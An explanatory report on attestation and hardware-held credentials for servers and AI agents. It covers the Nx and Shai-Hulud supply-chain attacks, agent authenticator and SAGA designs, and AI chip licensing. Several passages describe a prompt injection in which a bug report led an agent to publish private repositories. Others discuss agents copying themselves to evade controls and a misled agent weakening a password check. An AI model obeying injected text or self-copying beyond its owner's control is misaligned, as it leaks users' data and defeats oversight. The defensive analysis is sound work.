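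The researchers who found the flaw in attested TLS call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They compare the flaw's severity score, 7.5 out of 10, with lower scores for attacks on the chips, and with WireTap and TEE.fail, which have no score. The comparison with those two is unfair, because they have no score as a result of Intel and AMD ruling physical attacks out of scope. But this flaw did allow attacks over a network, without an interposer.

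Sakurai takes a milder view. If the quote includes the server's key, a relay attack requires the private key, which Sakurai assumes only a physical attack could extract. Proof that the machine is in a guarded building would then be enough. But Sardar and colleagues say a key can also leak through bugs in the customer's own program or because someone loaded it from outside. Bugs that leak keys are common enough that a service shouldn't rely on having none.

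### Work on a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has set up a working group called SEAT to standardise attestation over TLS. Sardar (2026), who argued for creating the group, says it is the first at the IETF with formal analysis in its charter.

The group's requirements are still in draft. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) calls for evidence that is fresh, tied to one connection, and used in addition to the usual certificate. It also calls for tying the evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives the machine. The identifier is meant to stop diversion attacks, in which an attacker redirects a client to a different genuine machine running identical software, perhaps one with an interposer in it.

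Participants disagree about when the server should send its quote. One proposal keeps a quote in the handshake, so the client can refuse a bad server before the connection opens, and adds more quotes later. Sardar and colleagues want all quotes to come after the handshake, when they can include a value that depends on the finished connection's keys. They consider the early quote needless complexity because long connections need repeated checks anyway. Their case seems strong, although a client that waits for a later quote must send nothing sensitive before it arrives.

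Gu and colleagues built that waiting period into a system called TLSLatch, which works with existing programs and certificates. It attests the number that the server sends in the key exchange and holds back the client's outgoing data until the check succeeds. In the toy example, the quote would cover the real server's 27, but the hospital received 7 from the attacker, so the check would fail. If the attacker forwards 27 instead, the numbers match, but the attacker doesn't know the server's secret number and so can't compute the key. On small requests, TLSLatch took 57% to 66% less time than a design that puts one encrypted connection inside another.

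TLSLatch still accepts any machine that the client's policy allows. An attacker who has stolen the genomics firm's certificate key could run the approved software on a TDX server at home, give the hospital a quote for that connection, and read the records off the memory wires. To prevent that, the hospital would also have to check who owns the processor.

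## AI agents: hardware-held credentials and attested surroundings

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next. A coding agent might log in to several services to read a bug report, edit a program, run the tests and publish a new version. Whether it runs on an employee's laptop or in a rented enclave, those services need to know whom it acts for and what it may do.

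AI agents are harder to constrain than most software. Their instructions, memory and tools are ordinary files, so anyone who can read the files can copy the agent. Agents often log in with keys that work from any machine. They also read text by strangers, and a language model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a malicious bug report in a public code repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. A single token gave the agent access to every repository its user could reach. The paper also cites a survey of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that connect AI agents to outside tools. Of these, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access.

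### The Nx theft

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software with about six million installs a week. They had stolen the project's publishing token for npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages. The malicious versions stayed up for four hours, according to *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account (Strumpflohner, 2025). They searched each developer's machine for secrets and posted what they found in public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

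GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked secrets, found 2,349 different credentials in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half still worked. In its summary, GitGuardian counts the 1,079 repositories as developer machines, but one machine could create several. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined a sample of 250 cases involving 225 people. At that ratio, 1,079 repositories would come from about 970 people.

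The malware also tried to use AI tools on the victims' machines to list files that might hold secrets. GitGuardian found that the malware targeted these tools on 366 systems and got the list on only 95 (26%). Many of the tools refused, and some replied that the request looked like an attempt to collect credentials. This was encouraging, but the malware's own script could read the victims' files without an AI tool.

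Two days later the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. They no longer needed the victims' machines, because the tokens worked from anywhere. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories exposed this way, with another 82,901 secrets in them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the first leaked files. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens itself.

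Keys held in TPMs would have prevented most of this second stage, but would have done less against the first, when the malware ran on the victims' own machines.

### A worm that logs in as its victims

The Shai-Hulud worm, malware that spreads by itself, compromised more than 500 npm packages in September 2025, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The worm stole a developer's credentials, logged in to npm as that developer, and added itself to the developer's other packages. Anyone who installed one of those packages could then have their own credentials stolen.

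Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that a new version of the worm appeared in August 2026 and reached more than 400 packages. It began with the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with over 600 million downloads a month. The worm looked for more than 300 kinds of credential, including those for AI tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also changed other people's code under the author name "claude", presumably to make the changes look like an AI agent's routine work.

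The worm could spread through npm only if it found a token that allowed publishing without a second factor. Developers create such tokens because an automated program can't touch a security key or type a code from a phone. Passkeys pose the same problem for an AI agent because they need a person's gesture at each login.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's design, published in November 2026, is meant to give AI agents the protection of a passkey without requiring a gesture for every action. It treats the agent and every program the agent starts as untrusted. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware and requests the signatures. Another program, the runtime, launches the agent and controls its network connections.

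Suppose a developer called Maya wants an agent to fix bugs in a payroll program for a week.

1. The runtime asks the code-hosting service to register the agent, and the service returns a nonce.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for this agent and this service alone. It also produces an attestation that covers the nonce.
3. Maya reads a mandate in plain language. The agent may read the payroll repository and propose changes, must ask before it publishes anything, and loses its access after seven days. She signs a hash of the mandate with an ordinary passkey.
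4. The service checks the attestation, the mandate and Maya's signature. It stores the agent's public key as a separate credential, which it can revoke without touching Maya's own login.
5. When the agent wants to do something, the authenticator compares the action with the mandate. If the mandate allows it, the authenticator signs a statement that contains the action, the service's address, a fresh challenge and a counter.
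6. If the action needs approval, the authenticator first sends a summary to Maya's phone. Her passkey signs a hash of that one request, so nobody can use her approval for a different one.

The runtime takes the service's address from the live connection, much as a browser does for a passkey. If a hidden instruction sends the agent to a fake code-hosting site, the agent has no key for that address and can't make the authenticator use the real site's key there.

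The service then makes its own checks, in this order:

1. The credential exists, and nobody has revoked it.
2. The address in the statement is the service's own.
3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter is higher than last time.
6. The statement refers to the mandate that Maya registered, which hasn't expired and permits the action.
7. The key's protection meets the level that the mandate and the service require.
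8. If the action needs approval, Maya's approval of this exact request is attached.

An agent that passes gets a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's hardware key. Websites use the same kind of counter to detect copied passkeys, and Ganesan would revoke a credential whose counter fails to rise. That may be too strict for an agent that sends several requests at once, because request 42 could arrive before request 41.

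For the seventh check, Ganesan sorts hardware and software into four assurance levels, so that a service doesn't have to understand every manufacturer's format.

| Level | Where the key is | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | Ordinary software | A key file on a disk |
| AL1 | A system key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud provider's identity for the program | A cloud workload's login |
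| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, on a machine that doesn't isolate the agent's code | TPM 2.0, Apple's Secure Enclave, Android's StrongBox |
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment that isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime | SEV-SNP, TDX, Amazon's Nitro |

For example, a service could accept AL1 for reading but require AL2 and a person's approval for publishing. AL2 covers only how the key is protected, so a laptop with a compromised kernel could still qualify. AL3 also covers the agent's surroundings, but TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge a TDX quote.

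An agent may hand part of its work to another agent if its mandate allows this. The second agent gets its own key and a mandate that must be narrower than the first agent's. Ganesan applies the same rule when work moves from a laptop to the cloud, so the laptop's key never has to leave its TPM.

### What the design leaves out

Ganesan has not built a full version of the authenticator, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how people use it. The security analysis is informal. Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked both the Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm. This seems plausible for thieves working from their own machines, but nobody has tested it by attacking a working system.

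The design also does not protect against attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it launched, and it relies on the operating system to identify them. An administrator can defeat that check and request signatures for other programs.

Even this attacker couldn't copy the keys, and the service would still refuse actions outside the mandate. The mandate is more vulnerable. If Maya reads it on a compromised laptop, malware could show her one text and have her passkey sign the hash of another. Approving it on a phone would be safer, if the phone generates the text it displays from the mandate it is signing.

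Approvals also depend on people reading them. Ganesan limits approval requests to the actions listed in the mandate, but acknowledges that people may tire of them and that only user studies can show how carefully people check them. If an agent makes 300 requests a day and a fifth need approval, its owner has to make 60 decisions a day and will probably soon stop reading them.

### When an agent copies itself

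Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and tested SAGA, a system for controlling contact between AI agents, and considered what would happen if an agent copied itself. A central registry called the Provider records each agent and its owner. Only people can register agents, and an outside identity service checks that they are human. Each owner writes a policy stating which other agents may contact theirs and how often.

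The Provider enforces these policies with one-time keys. An agent uses one key to get an access token from the agent it is contacting, and the token expires after a set time or number of requests.

A copy of an agent can't register itself, so it has to use its parent's identity, keys and tokens. One of the researchers' sample policies gives a calendar agent 15 one-time keys. If each token allows ten requests, that agent can make 150 requests. A thousand copies would have to share the same 150, though they could use them up faster. If the owner deactivates the parent, the copies lose their access too.

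SAGA keeps agents' private keys in ordinary software, so it limits what copies of an agent can do but doesn't prevent copying. An agent communicating with a copy can't tell it from the original. Moving the keys into a TPM could stop copies on other machines from using the original's identity.

SAGA blocked seven of the eight kinds of attack the researchers tried, including an agent's attempt to register copies of itself. In the eighth, an attacker with a valid token could use it until it ran out. The protection added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes. However, the researchers assumed in their tests that no agent could get past the check that a person was registering it, and the limit on copies depends heavily on that check.

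### One TPM for each email sender

*Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, February 2026) proposes making each automated email sender prove that it has a TPM. Drake doubts that checks such as bot-detection puzzles will keep working, because AI agents can solve the puzzles and write a different message to every recipient, so fake identities cost almost nothing.

The TPM signs a hash of the message and the time, and the email carries certificates that lead back to the TPM's manufacturer. The receiving server checks them and computes a fingerprint of the endorsement key. It can then limit how much mail it accepts under each fingerprint and record which fingerprints have been used to send spam. Drake advises against using this for personal email, because the fingerprint would identify the sender's computer in every message.

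Drake estimates that each identity would cost a spammer $500 to $2,000, including a machine to hold the TPM, or at least $500 million for a million identities. But a spammer doesn't need a separate machine for each chip. At Garrett's price of about $20 for a substitute TPM, a million identities would cost about $20 million, which is still far more than a million free email addresses.

Drake also puts the cost of extracting a TPM's key at $50,000 to $200,000. Jacob and colleagues did it on AMD's firmware TPMs with $195 of equipment. The lower cost matters less for spam than for impersonation, because each extracted key still gives the spammer only one identity.

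Infected computers are a greater weakness, since each already has a genuine TPM. As Drake acknowledges, someone who controls 10,000 of them has 10,000 accepted identities. Mail servers could then permanently associate the owners' TPMs with spam. Virtual TPMs weaken the limit further, because whoever runs the hypervisor can create as many as they like. Drake suggests that mail servers should trust virtual TPMs less.

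The February proposal presented the signature as proof that the machine with the TPM had composed the message. In an April replacement, Drake narrowed this to proof that the sender has access to the hardware. An agent can write a message on one machine and have another sign it. The signature doesn't cover the boot registers, so it gives the recipient no evidence of what software the signing machine runs.

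The April version also accepts smart cards, virtual TPMs and software keys, but assigns less trust to the weaker kinds. Drake's organisation, 1id.com, already runs a service based on the proposal. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. As of August, no IETF group had adopted Drake's, which was due to expire on 31 October.

### Tying an action record to a quote

Someone investigating an agent's mistake may want to know which model and software produced it. The agent's own log is weak evidence of this, because altered software could write a false log and sign it correctly. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) therefore ties an entry in such a log to a TPM quote.

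Sokolov gave the TPM a value computed from the verifier's nonce and a hash of the outcome in the agent's record, instead of the nonce alone, so that the quote covered both. A simulated start-up filled registers 0 to 3, with a value representing the model in register 3. Sokolov then tried four cases.

| What Sokolov presented | Result | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The approved state and a fresh nonce | Attested | The signature was valid and the registers matched |
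| A different model value in register 3 | Contested | The signature was valid but the registers didn't match |
| An old quote in answer to a new nonce | Expired | The quote contained the wrong nonce |
| A forged outcome with the original quote | Rejected | The quote covered a different outcome |

The second case is the most useful. The agent's record was in order and showed a properly authorised action, but the quote showed that the model was not the approved one. An auditor with only the record would have missed this.

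Sokolov's experiment used an emulated TPM on one workstation, so it shows that the protocol works but provides no evidence about hardware security. The action record was invented. The value in register 3 was a label, but a real system would need a hash of the model's files. A simple substitute for a full verifier checked the results. Sokolov states all these limits and notes that SGX enclaves already bind data to quotes in a similar way.

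A working system would need trustworthy software to hash the model as it loads. Many agents run on a laptop but use a model on a company's servers, which the laptop's TPM can't measure. The company would have to attest those servers and tie the evidence to the agent's request. Chuang and colleagues showed how easily such a tie can fail when they used borrowed GPU attestations.

An inspector also can't reproduce the action from a valid quote alone. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Sokolov notes that an exact repeat would require a record of the model's settings and the state of its random-number generator. The inspector would also need the same numerical software, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change how the result is rounded.

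### Copies, borrowed hosts and misled agents

If an attacker copies Maya's payroll agent to a rented server, or the agent copies itself there, what the copy can do depends on what each service requires. The same requirements affect the original agent quite differently if it reads a malicious instruction.

| What the service requires | A copy on another machine | The original agent, misled by text |
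| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary token | Gets in if it has the token | Gets in |
| A key in an enrolled TPM | Fails | Gets in |
| Any genuine TPM | Gets in under a new identity, using the other machine's TPM | Gets in |
| An enrolled key and a mandate | Fails | Can do whatever the mandate permits |
| An enrolled key, a mandate and a person's approval | Fails | Can do what the mandate permits, if the person approves |

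A copy that fails these checks can keep running on any machine that doesn't restrict which programs it runs. It can also use any service that accepts an ordinary password or requires no login.

If an agent relies on a model that a company hosts, the company could require a hardware-held key for each request. A copy of the agent without the key would have its instructions and memory but no model to act on them, so restricting access to the model could matter more than restricting access to other services. The requirement would not affect an agent whose files include the model.

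If the copy still controls software on Maya's laptop, it could also use the key there. The Agent Authenticator checks which program is making the request, which should prevent this unless the attacker has administrator rights.

An attack on the software project TanStack in May 2026 shows how much an intruder can do from a project's build machine. The attackers published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) quotes TanStack's statement that no npm tokens were stolen. Instead, the attackers took a login token from the memory of a running build machine. VentureBeat reports that every malicious version carried a valid signed statement of where it came from. The statements were accurate, because TanStack's own build system had produced the packages.

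TanStack used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts logins from a project's build system instead of a stored token. Nx adopted the same method after suffering its own theft, but Strumpflohner says a person there must now also approve each release with a second factor. The TanStack attack took six minutes and needed no one's approval, so this extra step might have stopped it.

An attacker needs even less access to mislead an agent, and doing so leaves the approved hashes unchanged, just as running a hostile script in an approved interpreter does. In the 2025 case, a mandate limited to one repository would have kept the agent out of the private ones. But if a bug report leads Maya's agent to weaken the payroll program's password check, the change is within the agent's mandate and the service will accept it. Maya or a colleague has to catch it in code review.

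### Licences for AI chips

Services can't restrict a copy of an AI agent that doesn't need them, but every copy needs a processor, and large models need many powerful ones. Some researchers have therefore proposed building checks into AI chips. In 2024 James Petrie described a scheme called offline licensing, in which a regulator signs a licence for a particular chip and a limited amount of use. The chip's firmware checks the signature and tracks use. When the licence runs out, the firmware disables the chip until the owner supplies a new licence. Other versions would let the chip continue at reduced speed.

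Petrie argued that a firmware update could add a basic version of offline licensing to existing chips if they can already verify their firmware, refuse older versions of it and store a little data securely. The owner could deliver each licence as a file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

A licence limits how much a chip computes, whatever the program, so Maya's copied agent could still run on a licensed chip. To check what chips are computing, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that they occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would later have to show inspectors a training history that accounts for the snapshots. Shavit aimed to detect very large training runs, which use thousands of chips for weeks. An agent running on a handful of chips would be much harder to notice.

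As in online games, the chip's owner may be the adversary, but here the owner could be a government. Petrie conceded that physical attacks could defeat the basic version, though they might be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The faulTPM attack took two to three hours per machine. If unlocking an AI chip took two hours, 10,000 chips would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten technicians, which a large company or a state could afford. A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because the same program might unlock every chip.

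Licences also create a risk for owners who follow the rules. Whoever issues them could shut down computers in a hospital or another country, and an outage at the regulator could do the same. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches because hostile actors could exploit them.

### Verification without trusting the chip

Attacks such as TEE.fail give inspectors good reason to doubt a chip's evidence when the chip is in the other side's building. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues examined how countries could verify an agreement on AI. Besides security features in the chips, they considered separate monitoring devices and evidence from people, such as whistleblowers.

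A monitoring device on the network cables between servers could store hashes of the data that passes through, while the owner keeps the data itself. Both sides would inspect the device's design. Inspectors could later choose some of the recorded jobs at random, check the owner's data against the hashes, and rerun the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If a chip had secretly done different work, the results should not match.

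Inspectors could repeat only a random sample of the recorded jobs. If 1% of the jobs broke the agreement, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to allow for the small rounding differences that Sokolov describes, but not so much that an owner could hide other work in them.

With this method, the two sides rely on the monitoring device and the second set of computers instead of the chip, and they can build and guard that equipment together. Baker and colleagues cautioned that much of the technology still had to be built and tested. The device also can't record computers that aren't connected to it, so inspectors would need to look for hidden computers by counting chips, measuring electricity use and visiting buildings. They could do this for large data centres, but not for every gaming PC that could run a small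 model.
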